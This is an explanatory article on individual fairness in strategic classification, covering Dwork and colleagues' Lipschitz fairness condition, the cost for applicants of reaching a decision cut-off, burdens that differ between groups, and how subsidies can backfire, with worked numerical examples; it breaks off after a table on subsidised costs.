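# Individual Fairness When People Can Change Their Features

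## Decision rules and people who can change their features

Individual fairness requires an institution's decision rule to give similar chances of each outcome to applicants who are similar for the task at hand. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defined this requirement mathematically, treating each person's features as fixed. But real applicants can change their features to some extent. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who temporarily inflates reported income. Students retake admission tests, and some switch schools to get a better class rank. When people respond to a rule in this way, two applicants who began almost alike can receive opposite decisions, or the same decision after spending very different amounts of effort or money. The small literature on what individual fairness should require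 in such cases builds on a model from *strategic classification*, the part of machine learning that deals with people who adapt to the rule used to judge them.

### Features, scores and cut-offs

A person's features, written x, are the facts that the institution sees, such as income, test results or employment history. The institution cannot see whether the person is qualified, for example whether a borrower will repay. It therefore condenses the features into a score l(x) that rises with the chance that the person is qualified. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses that chance itself as the score. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) notes that the credit score may work just as well for a bank that lends on credit scores.

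The simplest decision rule is a cut-off, which the papers call a threshold. The institution accepts everyone whose score is at least t and rejects everyone else. A randomised rule is more general. It assigns each set of features x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, the probability that the institution accepts a person with those features. With a fixed cut-off, every f(x) is 0 or 1. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, describe two ways to read a randomised rule. The institution may set an acceptance probability for every possible x, or it may publish a list of ordinary rules with the probability of each and draw one later. A cut-off drawn from a probability distribution is an example of the second.

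### The game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils' success in school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home. An admissions office could use that number to predict success, but only until parents learn of it and buy books to leave unread in the attic. The paper models this as a game with a fixed order of moves.

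1. The institution publishes a rule f and commits to it.
2. Each person sees f and may change the original features x to changed features x', at a manipulation cost c(x, x').
3. The institution applies f to the changed features.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning one in which the first player's commitment is visible before the second player moves. If acceptance is worth 1, a person who moves from x to x' has a net payoff of

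f(x') − c(x, x').

The best response is the x' that makes this number as large as possible, and staying at x, which costs nothing, is always among the options. Under a rule that only ever answers yes or no, the best response takes a simple form. Someone whose original features already suffice does nothing. Anyone else looks for the cheapest features that would bring acceptance and moves there if the price is below the gain. (Hardt and colleagues code rejection as −1 and acceptance as 1, so in their paper the gain is 2 and people will pay up to 2. With the coding 0 and 1, the limit is 1.)

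The institution wants correct decisions and chooses its rule with people's responses in mind. In a small example from Braverman and Garg, scores run from 1 to 100, people who start at 50 or above are qualified, and gaining each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. A cut-off at 50 would let in unqualified people who start at 48 or 49, because they need only one or two points. A cut-off at 52 gets every decision right. A person at 50 can reach it with effort worth two thirds of the value of acceptance, while a person at 49 would need effort worth the full value and so stays away. However, qualified people at 50 and 51 must now make an effort to prove they are qualified, even though their original scores already showed it.

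How people respond to a decision rule depends on what manipulation costs. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) identifies two main families of cost function. In one, the cost grows with the distance between x and x'. In the other, each set of features has its own cost, and the cost of changing features is the difference between the two sets, as when a household with 50 books pays for 50 more to reach 100. Zuo and Khalili let the cost depend only on the rise in score. A rise of r costs g(r), where g is a strictly increasing function with g(0) = 0. Under a cut-off rule, everyone then has the same manipulation range, which is the largest rise in score that is worth its cost in order to get in. People whose original score is below the cut-off by no more than this range raise it exactly to the cut-off, because going higher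 would cost more and gain nothing.

Zuo and Khalili forbid people to lower their scores, whereas Milli and colleagues let them do so without effort. Under a cut-off this difference doesn't matter, because nobody gains by looking worse. But effortless downward movement means that Milli and colleagues only need to study cut-offs when they consider yes-or-no rules. Suppose a rule accepts some scores and rejects others. People above the lowest accepted score can move down to it without effort, and people below will aim for it because it is the easiest accepted score to reach. The rule therefore accepts the same people as a cut-off at that score.

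### A worked example

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, acceptance is worth 1, raising a score costs 10 per unit, and the cut-off is 0.6. Raising a score by 0.1 then costs as much as acceptance is worth, so the manipulation range is 0.1.

| Original score | Rise needed | Cost of that rise | Best response | Outcome | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.300 | 3.00 | stay | rejected | 0 |
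| 0.499 | 0.101 | 1.01 | stay | rejected | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.099 | 0.99 | move to 0.6 | accepted | 0.01 |
| 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.50 | move to 0.6 | accepted | 0.50 |
| 0.599 | 0.001 | 0.01 | move to 0.6 | accepted | 0.99 |
| 0.800 | none | 0 | stay | accepted | 1 |

The published cut-off is 0.6, but everyone who starts at 0.5 or above ends up accepted, because the effective cut-off for starting values is the published one minus the manipulation range of 0.1. A person who starts at exactly 0.5 would lose 1 by moving and gain 1 by being accepted, so they are indifferent. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put, while Zuo and Khalili assume that the person moves. The example follows Zuo and Khalili, but the choice makes no substantive difference because it affects only a single point.

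The applicant at 0.501 accepts a cost of 0.99 for a prize worth 1, and would do so only with exact knowledge of the cut-off, the cost and the original score. That is a demanding assumption. Podimata notes that people seldom know the full rule, and that no one model of partial knowledge has become standard. Milli and colleagues think it unlikely that people play exact best responses. There is still a case for assuming a public rule. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. The sharp line at 0.5 is probably best read as an idealisation of a blurrier boundary.

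Costs can also change quickly, and the dividing line moves with them. If a unit of score cost 5 instead of 10, the manipulation range would double to 0.2 and everyone from 0.4 upward would get in. Something like this happened on the online labour platform Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave members on its higher-priced plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a job post in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared workers with and without access, and estimate that using the tool raised the textual match between letter and post by 1.31 standard deviations. Before the launch, workers with better-matched letters were more likely to get a callback from the employer. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' past records. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same platform to simulate a market in which written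 applications reveal nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hire workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. The employers on Freelancer.com had published no cut-off, so the parallel with the model is loose, but as the model predicts, the feature became less useful once it was easier to manipulate.

### Limits on how fast a quantity may change

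To state what is troubling about the line at 0.5, one needs a measure of how abruptly a quantity changes from one person to the next. A Lipschitz condition supplies it. A function q of the score satisfies the condition with constant K if, for every pair of scores a and b,

|q(a) − q(b)| ≤ K · |a − b|.

On a graph, this means that no straight line joining two points of the curve is steeper than K. The 2011 definition of individual fairness is a similar condition, but it replaces the gap between two scores with a measure of how different two people are.

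If we ignore manipulation, a randomised rule that accepts a person with score s with probability s² is a smooth case. It satisfies the condition with K = 2 because, for any two scores a and b, a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b), and a + b is at most 2 when scores stop at 1. People with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 are accepted with probabilities of about 0.249 and 0.251.

In the worked example, the decision as a function of the original score is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. Between 0.499 and 0.501 the decision changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, so K would have to be at least 500. Between 0.4999 and 0.5001 it would have to be at least 5,000. For any K, some pair of possible scores on either side of the step is closer together than 1/K and violates the inequality, so the decision does not meet a Lipschitz condition for any K. Manipulation moves the step from 0.6 to 0.5 but does not remove it.

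The cost that people incur also jumps at 0.5, from zero to 1, and then falls steadily to zero at 0.6. The net payoff is zero up to 0.5, rises steadily to 1 at 0.6 and stays there, so it satisfies a Lipschitz condition with K = 10, the cost per unit of score. The two people at 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions, and their costs are zero and 0.99, yet their net payoffs differ by only 0.01 because the successful applicant's cost nearly equals the benefit of being accepted. Whether this rule treats neighbours alike therefore depends on whether one compares their decisions, costs or net payoffs.

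### Gaming and improvement

A person who changes their features may or may not become better qualified. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a change gaming if it alters the prediction but not the person's true qualification, and improvement if it alters both for the better. Their example is a software company whose hiring filter rewards contributions to open-source projects. If writing such code makes people better engineers, an applicant who contributes more has improved. If skilled engineers tend to contribute but learn nothing from it, the same extra work is gaming. The applicant's effort and rise in score may be the same in both cases, but the causal link between the feature and the skill differs. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as discovering such causal links.

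Kleinberg and Raghavan object to treating all effort as gaming. A student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating, and a teacher who sees only the score cannot tell which, but may be able to choose grading weights that make studying the better use of time. More recent models allow for both gaming and improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people choose between manipulation, which is easier but may fail, and improvement, which is harder but sure to work, and those close to the cut-off choose manipulation. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies rules that add up weighted features, in a model where people's responses to a rule can raise their real qualifications.

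Most models relevant to individual fairness assume gaming. Braverman and Garg do so explicitly. Zuo and Khalili describe people as improving their features, but they compute the rule's errors from the original scores, so in their model too, a higher score makes nobody more qualified. This assumption affects what counts as fair. If the score in the worked example is the probability of being qualified, then under gaming the applicant who moves from 0.501 to 0.6 still has a 50.1% chance of being qualified, hardly better than the rejected neighbour's 49.9%. If the same move were real improvement, the applicant's chance would be 60%, which would give some basis for treating the two differently.

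The institution sees people's features only after they have changed them. Everyone who began between 0.5 and 0.6 is now at exactly 0.6, so the institution cannot tell an applicant who started at 0.501 from one who started at 0.599 and moved at almost no cost. The applicant from 0.501 also looks clearly better than one who stayed at 0.499, although they started almost level. An individual fairness requirement must specify which of these people count as similar, and whether the institution must treat them alike in the decision, the cost, or the benefit minus the cost.

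## The 2011 definition of individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues answered these questions for cases where nobody can change their features. They posted *Fairness Through Awareness* in 2011 and published it at a theoretical computer science conference in 2012. In their definition, a public function assigns a distance to every pair of people, and two people count as similar if that distance is small. The thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) traces the idea to Aristotle's principle that like cases deserve like treatment. The 2011 paper expressed the principle as an inequality that an institution can satisfy or violate.

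The paper's main example is advertising. In 2010 The Wall Street Journal reported that the ad network x+1 collected data on people's browsing, location and shopping and used it to sort people into 66 groups. Capital One then used a visitor's group to decide which credit card to show. The danger is steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues do not trust the vendor, their term for the company that wants to classify people, so they leave the classification to a separate data owner, here the ad network. The vendor says how much it would lose from each possible assignment, and the data owner finds the fair assignment that suits the vendor best.

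### The condition

Let V be the set of people and A the set of possible outcomes. A rule M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over the outcomes, and the institution decides about x by drawing an outcome from M(x). The similarity metric d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task, and a second function D measures how different two probability distributions are. The rule satisfies the (D, d)-Lipschitz condition if, for every pair of people x and y,

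D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

The condition has no constant K because changing the scale of d has the same effect. If d(x, y) is K times the gap between two scores, the inequality becomes the Lipschitz condition for scores. The function d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is zero from a person to themselves. It can also be zero for two different people, who must then get identical probabilities. For some results d must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two people is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. A large d permits different treatment without requiring it, so a rule that gives everyone the same distribution always satisfies the condition.

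Dwork and colleagues consider two choices for D. The first is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all outcomes a and halves the sum:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

When the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection, this is simply the gap between the two acceptance probabilities, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, note. The second choice uses ratios. The relative measure D∞(P, Q) is the largest value, over all outcomes a, of

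log max{ P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a) }.

The two measures can give very different results for the same gap in acceptance probabilities:

| Acceptance probabilities | Total variation | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite |

Total variation never exceeds 1, so it suits a metric on which the distance is close to 0 for very similar people and close to 1 for very different people. Dwork and colleagues consider the need for this scaling a weakness. The relative measure, D∞, has no upper limit, so it suits a metric on which similar people have a distance well below 1 and dissimilar people can be any distance apart. The constraint weakens as the distance grows. D∞ is also stricter, since a rule that satisfies the condition with D∞ satisfies it with D_tv for the same d.

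The choice between total variation and the relative measure matters most for outcomes that are rare for everybody. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers set up Google accounts, half marked male and half female, and had them visit job sites. One advertisement for jobs paying over $200,000 then appeared 1,816 times to the male accounts and 311 times to the female ones. If such an advertisement fills only a small share of the slots, this nearly sixfold difference makes little difference to total variation but is large in the relative measure. But under the relative measure, a bank that is certain to refuse its worst applicant must also refuse everyone at a finite distance from that applicant.

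Differential privacy, a guarantee for people whose records are in a database, has the same form when the relative measure is used. Here x and y are databases, and M(x) is the distribution of answers an analyst might receive to a query. The distance d(x, y) is a small number ε times the number of records in one database but not the other. The Lipschitz condition then means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, so the analyst can learn little from the answer about whether that person is in the database. Dwork and colleagues present their fairness condition as a generalisation of this guarantee, and they adapt one of its standard algorithms to find fair rules faster.

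### Why the rule has to be random

A fixed yes-or-no rule accepts each person with probability 0 or 1. The total variation distance between any two people's outcomes is therefore 0 or 1, so the condition requires the same decision for any two people with d(x, y) below 1. Suppose d is the gap between two scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a score of 0.5 is less than 1 away from everyone else, so everyone must get the same decision as that person, and a fixed rule can satisfy the condition only by accepting everybody or rejecting everybody.

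Setting the metric d to a larger multiple of the gap does not help, because a jump from 0 to 1 breaks the Lipschitz condition for every constant K. A randomised rule avoids the problem because its acceptance probability can rise gradually. If d is ten times the gap, that probability could rise from 0 at a score of 0.55 to 1 at 0.65.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that drawing at random from a short list of yes-or-no rules is not enough to satisfy the definition when features vary continuously. If an institution picks one of N rules with equal probability, and at least one of them accepts some people and rejects others, then there are pairs of people, as close together as one likes, who have at least a 1/N chance of getting opposite decisions. With 100 rules, that chance is at least 1%. An institution can make the probabilities rise smoothly by drawing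 a cut-off from a continuous distribution or by setting each person's acceptance probability directly.

Wu and colleagues point out that a randomised rule may give the same person different decisions on different occasions, which conflicts with an ordinary sense of fairness. People can also exploit such a rule if they are able to keep trying until they succeed.

### The best fair rule as a linear program

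Many rules satisfy the condition, including useless ones that ignore the applicants' features altogether. To choose among them, Dwork and colleagues let the institution specify a loss L(x, a) for giving outcome a to person x. Writing μ_x for the distribution M(x), the problem is then to

minimise the average over all x in V of Σ μ_x(a) · L(x, a),

subject to D(μ_x, μ_y) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y in V,

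where each μ_x is a probability distribution over A.

With either choice of D this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, and the loss and the constraints involve only sums of these probabilities multiplied by known numbers. For two outcomes and total variation, each pair of people adds two constraints, p_x − p_y ≤ d(x, y) and p_y − p_x ≤ d(x, y), where p_x is the probability that person x is accepted. With the relative measure, the constraints are μ_x(a) ≤ e^(d(x, y)) · μ_y(a), which are also linear because d is known in advance.

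The program's size grows only polynomially with the number of people and outcomes, but the number of people can be very large. De Raaij notes that if V has to contain every possible applicant, described by m yes-or-no features, then V has 2^m members, which is more than a billion for thirty features. Dwork and colleagues take V to be the set of real individuals, and note that an institution with data on only some of them must also extend the rule to the rest.

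A case with three people can be solved by hand. Take the applicants with scores of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8 from the worked example, and suppose that they cannot change their scores. Each score is the person's probability of being qualified, and the institution loses 1 for every wrong decision. If it accepts a person with score s with probability p, the expected loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = s + p(1 − 2s).

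For the three applicants together this comes to

1.65 + 0.4·p₁ − 0.1·p₂ − 0.6·p₃.

Without a fairness condition, the institution would reject the first applicant and accept the other two, for a loss of 0.95. If d is the gap between scores, p₂ can exceed p₁ by at most 0.25 and p₃ can exceed p₁ by at most 0.5. The loss falls as p₂ and p₃ rise, so both should be as high as p₁ allows. Setting p₂ = p₁ + 0.25 and p₃ = p₁ + 0.5 gives a loss of 1.325 − 0.3·p₁, which falls as p₁ rises until p₃ reaches 1 at p₁ = 0.5. Raising p₁ further increases the loss because p₃ cannot rise with it. The best fair rule therefore accepts the applicants with probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, for a loss of 1.175.

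The weakest applicant gets an even chance because the institution wants the strongest one so much. If the institution accepts the person at 0.8 with certainty, the metric does not let it give the person at 0.3 less than 0.5. A more generous metric relaxes this link and lowers the loss:

| Distance between two people | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fairness condition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
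| twice the score gap | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| the score gap | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.175 |
| zero for every pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 |

The rule depends on the losses as well as the metric. Dwork and colleagues give the example of two advertisers, one looking for people with good credit and the other selling a product for people with poor credit. If the second advertiser's losses are the reverse of those above, the probabilities under the score-gap metric are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

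### Where the metric comes from

The definition depends heavily on the metric d, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. The metric is specific to a task, since two people can be alike as borrowers and very different as patients. Ideally it captures how similar people truly are for that task. Where nobody knows this, it should be the best approximation that society can agree on. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, they assume the metric is public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. This fits their distrust of the vendor. A vendor that chose its own metric could escape the condition by declaring people dissimilar wherever it wanted to treat them differently.

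"Fairness Through Awareness" also argues that institutions already use metrics, often without making them public. Lenders compare applicants by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores and grades. A credit score is an imperfect example, though, because it is more naturally read as a measure of quality than of similarity. In medicine, the AALIM project helps cardiologists find a diagnosis by looking up what other doctors concluded about similar patients. The paper presents AALIM as a possible starting point, although the project does not supply the distances that the paper's method needs.

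Dwork and colleagues suggest several ways to build a new metric but do not work out any of them in full. Machine learning could estimate distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups may need human judgement and knowledge of the field. A panel of experts could judge selected pairs, though this leaves open how few pairs are enough to approximate all the other distances. De Raaij mentions asking randomly chosen people how similar two individuals seem and learning a metric from the answers. Dwork and colleagues also consider letting users of online services name the attributes that should not count, but other data may encode the same attributes without anyone realising it.

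In a 2016 interview, Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, Dwork explained why the metric is difficult to find. It has to compare people who may be quite different from each other, such as two college applicants who are still about equally desirable as students. Dwork doubted that people can agree on who should be treated like whom, and considered the problem much harder than differential privacy. George, in *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*, reports a further problem from a later Dwork lecture, that the metric would have to come from a fair system, which may not exist. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still lists the difficulty of finding a metric as a frequent obstacle to using the definition in practice.

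### Why equal rates for groups are not enough

Statistical parity is a simpler requirement that needs no metric. Members of a protected group S must receive each outcome at the same rate as everyone else. One advantage is that, under exact parity, a person's outcome gives no information about whether they belong to S, even if other data about them would. But Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds and individuals are still treated badly.

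In the first, the most talented students in S go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while in the rest of the population the reverse is true. An organisation that ignores this difference and recruits from finance can take equal shares of both groups but still pick the wrong people from S. It makes this mistake because it ignores group membership, which many people would expect to make a process fair. A good metric would place a talented engineer from S close to a talented financier from outside it. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that the paper's title came from this case, and that "awareness" meant awareness across cultures.

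The second example is a self-fulfilling prophecy. A company deliberately chooses unqualified members of S so that their poor performance will seem to justify rejecting the group later. A firm can do similar damage without malice if it interviews enough minority candidates to pass an audit but takes little care to choose the best ones. De Raaij gives a small numerical example with two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. The rule accepts the two qualified people in one group and the two unqualified people in the other. Both groups have a 50% acceptance rate, although every decision is right in the first group and wrong in the second. The Lipschitz condition excludes this rule if the metric puts qualified people from the two groups close together.

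The third example, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups. An advertiser can show a product to equal shares of S and of everyone else, but choose members of S who are likely to want it and outsiders who are not. The people who click on the advertisement will then mostly belong to S. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, construct an extreme case. In a population divided evenly and independently by race and gender, a rule accepts all black men and all white women and nobody else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people, but no black women. They propose requiring parity for a very large number of subgroups, a standard between fairness to a few broad groups and fairness to individuals.

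These examples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness, though it may still be desirable. Dwork and colleagues go on to study when their own condition leads to parity.

### How far apart the condition lets two groups drift

If two groups contain similar people, a rule that treats similar people similarly cannot treat the groups very differently on average. Dwork and colleagues make this precise with the Earthmover distance, which represents each group as a heap of earth with a total weight of 1, spread over people according to the group's make-up. Moving a weight h from person x to person y takes h · d(x, y) units of work. The Earthmover distance d_EM(S, T) is the least total work needed to turn heap S into heap T.

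The theorem concerns rules that satisfy the condition with total variation, for a metric d that obeys the triangle inequality. Under any such rule, the two groups' average probabilities of an outcome differ by at most d_EM(S, T). If in addition no two people are more than 1 apart, the bound is exact, meaning that some rule satisfying the condition produces a gap of that size. The first part has a short proof. Let h(x, y) be the weight moved from x to y in any plan that turns S into T, and let p be the probability of the outcome. Then

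average of p in S − average of p in T = Σ h(x, y) · (p_x − p_y) ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

and the cheapest plan gives the tightest bound. The same limit holds for the relative measure, but there the authors leave the exact size of the largest possible gap as an open question.

Suppose that half of group S has a score of 0.3 and half has 0.55, while half of group T has 0.55 and half has 0.8. Let d again be the gap in scores. Moving each half of S up by 0.25 turns it into T, and no other plan moves the scores by a smaller average distance. The best fair rule for the three applicants above had probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It accepts members of S at an average rate of 0.625 and members of T at 0.875, so the gap is 0.25, the most the theorem allows. If the metric is twice the score gap, the limit rises to 0.5, and the best fair rule, now with probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, reaches it too. A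 metric that permits more accurate decisions about individuals can therefore permit more inequality between groups.

When groups differ a great deal, the condition offers little protection against unequal rates. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which S makes up one tenth. If the population is 1,000, S has 100 members, 90 with low credit scores and 10 with high ones. The other 900 people include 90 with low scores and 810 with high ones. The metric places people with similar credit close together and the two credit classes far apart. The condition then allows a lender to show its better loan offer only to high scorers, who make up 10% of S and 90% of everyone else. A hostile lender could also replace the weaker offer with a message designed to drive customers away. It would lose 90% of S and only 10% of the others, without breaking the condition.

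Adding parity as a second requirement does not work well here. Members of S would have to get the better offer about as often as everyone else, so low scorers in S would have to be treated much like high scorers outside it. The Lipschitz condition would then require similar treatment for low scorers outside S, and almost everyone would end up with the same probabilities. "Fairness Through Awareness" therefore proposes fair affirmative action, which keeps parity but requires the Lipschitz condition only within each group and relaxes it between groups. The method first matches each member of S with a probability distribution over people outside S, so that the matches cover those people evenly and the total distance is as small as possible. It then solves the linear program only for people outside S, with a loss that also reflects the interests of members of S, and gives each member of S the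 outcome probabilities of their matches. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Dwork compared this to Texas's policy of guaranteeing the top students of every high school a place at a state university. Another option is to adjust the metric itself to account for unequal access to resources.

### One decision about people with fixed features

The 2011 condition applies to one rule at a time. It still holds after any later step that uses only the rule's outcome. If the ad network assigns people to categories fairly, for example, a vendor that chooses an advertisement from the category alone also satisfies the condition. Combining several fair rules, however, can violate it. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and each of two colleges accepts the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Both colleges satisfy the condition. But if they decide independently, the students'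 chances of getting into at least one college are 0.19 and 0.36, a difference of 0.17, which exceeds the 0.1 allowed. Dwork and Ilvento prove that such failures are possible under any non-trivial metric, and argue that one must first decide which outcome matters, such as a place at some college or a place with enough financial aid to attend.

The condition also compares only people's individual probabilities and ignores how their outcomes are related. An institution that accepts two applicants with probability 0.5 each may therefore toss one coin for both or a separate coin for each.

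For people who can respond to a rule, the most important property of the inequality is that the same x appears on both sides. The distance d(x, y) compares two people's features, and M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities the institution assigns to those features. Once people can change their features, the institution applies its rule to x', although the person began at x. A rule can then satisfy the condition for the features the institution sees but violate it for the features people started with. The inequality also has no term for the cost of moving from x to x'. Zuo and Khalili keep its form, but they measure the distance between original features and compare both the decisions people can expect after responding and their expected costs.

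## The unequal cost of reaching a cut-off

The 2011 condition leaves out the cost of being accepted. Two research teams independently studied this cost in papers presented at the same conference in 2019. Milli and colleagues measured the burden a rule places on people who deserve acceptance. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied the mistakes an institution makes when some people can change their features more easily than others. Both teams compared groups rather than individuals.

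Costs differ between groups for many reasons. Wealthier families can pay for test preparation and repeated attempts at an exam. Many high-achieving students from poor families never apply to selective colleges, apparently because they know less about these colleges, even though financial aid would often make them cheaper. Hu and colleagues add that the same fee is a greater burden for someone with little money.

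### Social burden

Milli and colleagues define a person's individual burden as the minimum cost to that person of getting accepted. The social burden of a rule is the average individual burden of qualified people. In the worked example, where raising a score costs 10 per unit, a person with score s below the cut-off t has a burden of 10(t − s), and a person at or above the cut-off has none.

A cut-off that defeats gaming raises this burden. Suppose that the score is the probability of being qualified and that the institution wants to make as few errors as possible. If nobody could change their score, the best cut-off would be 0.5. But if people can raise their scores by up to 0.1, a published cut-off of 0.5 lets in everyone from 0.4 upward, including people who are probably unqualified. Raising the published cut-off to 0.6 makes the effective cut-off 0.5, which keeps those people out and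 maximizes accuracy. Above 0.6, the institution starts to reject people who are probably qualified, and accuracy falls.

Raising the cut-off never reduces the burden, because reaching a higher cut-off never takes less effort than reaching a lower one. Any cut-off that is more accurate than 0.5 therefore places a higher burden on qualified people. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the social burden in the example is (10/3)·t³ at a cut-off of t, which gives 0.42 at 0.5 and 0.72 at 0.6. Milli and colleagues prove the general result whenever the effort required increases with the rise in score, provided that people can lower their scores without effort.

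The most accurate cut-off is therefore also the most burdensome one that an institution has reason to choose. Milli and colleagues recommend considering the values in between. After a natural disaster, for example, the people who most need aid may find it very hard to change their features, which is a reason to set a low cut-off. But an aid organisation with limited resources loses a lot if it ignores gaming altogether.

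### How a gap between groups arises

The social gap is the social burden of a disadvantaged group minus that of an advantaged group. It matters even if both groups are equally qualified, because members of the disadvantaged group may decide not to apply, or may start out with debts their competitors do not have. Milli and colleagues show that a gap can arise in two ways, and that in both cases raising the cut-off never narrows it.

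Qualified members of one group may score lower than equally qualified members of another. Suppose an employer counts grammatical errors in job applications because careless applicants make more of them. Qualified non-native speakers also make more errors than equally qualified native speakers, so they get lower scores. If raising a score costs 10 per unit, raising the cut-off by 0.01 adds 0.1 to the burden of every qualified person below it and nothing to the burden of people well above it. The group with more of its qualified members below the cut-off bears more of the increase, so the gap in burden between the groups widens.

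Alternatively, the groups may have the same scores but different costs. If every change costs group B κ times as much as group A, then B's burden is κ times A's at any cut-off, and the gap is

(κ − 1) × the social burden of group A.

Suppose the cost per unit in the worked example is 20 for B and 10 for A. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 then increases B's burden from 0.83 to 1.44 and widens the gap between B's burden and A's from 0.42 to 0.72.

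Much of this burden is hypothetical. At a cut-off of 0.6, a qualified person in group A with a score of 0.3 adds 3.00 to the group's total, although that person would never incur such a cost for something worth 1. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not require assuming that people respond optimally. Counting only the costs people actually incur would also make the disadvantaged group appear better off. At the same cut-off, qualified members of group A incur an average cost of 0.053, and those of group B only 0.028, because group B's manipulation range is only 0.05 and fewer of its members find it worthwhile to try. Under net payoff, which also counts the value of acceptance, the gap still never favours the disadvantaged group, but it no longer has to grow with the cut-off.

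Milli and colleagues illustrate their results with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so the gap between the two groups in the cost of reaching the cut-off widened as the cut-off rose, whatever cost per point the researchers assumed. The data don't include what it costs to raise a score, so the size of the gap is unknown.

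### One cut-off for two groups

Hu and colleagues ask which errors an institution makes if it knows each group's costs but must apply the same rule to everyone, as anti-discrimination law often requires. In their model, a person is qualified if their original score reaches a fixed level, so there is a correct decision for each person.

Suppose that people in both groups are qualified if they start with a score of at least 0.5, and that raising a score costs A 10 per unit and B 20. A cut-off of 0.6 classifies A perfectly, because exactly those who start at 0.5 or above can reach it. But members of B can raise their scores by only 0.05, so those who start between 0.5 and 0.55 are rejected despite being qualified. A cut-off of 0.55 classifies B perfectly but lets in unqualified members of A who start between 0.45 and 0.5. A cut-off between the two produces some errors of both kinds, and any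 cut-off outside this range does worse for one group without doing better for the other.

Whichever cut-off a sensible institution picks, its errors can therefore only be in favour of A and against B. Hu and colleagues prove this for any pair of increasing cost functions when there is a single score, and for linear costs when there are several features. How the errors divide between the groups depends on the shape of the costs. Suppose scores are evenly spread, the groups are equally large, both kinds of error count equally and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. Linear costs then give the same total error at every cut-off in the range. The institution does best to classify A perfectly if each further point costs more than the last, and B perfectly if each further point costs less.

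### How a subsidy can leave everyone worse off

Hu and colleagues prove that an obvious remedy, having the institution subsidize the disadvantaged group's costs, can leave some members of both groups worse off and benefit only the institution.

In the main example, members of A are qualified from 0.4 upward and members of B from 0.3, because B's scores understate its members' ability. Scores are evenly spread in both groups. Moving from x to y costs a member of B 12(√y − √x), and the same move costs a member of A less. Without a subsidy, the institution sets the cut-off at 0.398, which classifies B perfectly but admits unqualified members of A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. A cut-off of 0.546 would classify A perfectly but exclude qualified members of B who start below about 0.43, which is slightly worse for the institution.

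A subsidy changes this comparison. If the institution pays about 44% of B's costs, the cut-off of 0.546 excludes only those qualified members of B who start below 0.348. The institution now prefers the stricter cut-off, even after counting the cost of the subsidy. For members of B, the higher cut-off outweighs the help:

| Original score in group B | Cost without subsidy | Own share of cost with subsidy | Outcome with subsidy |
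|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.78 | 1.16 | gives up and is rejected |
| 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.99 | accepted |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 | accepted |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 | accepted |

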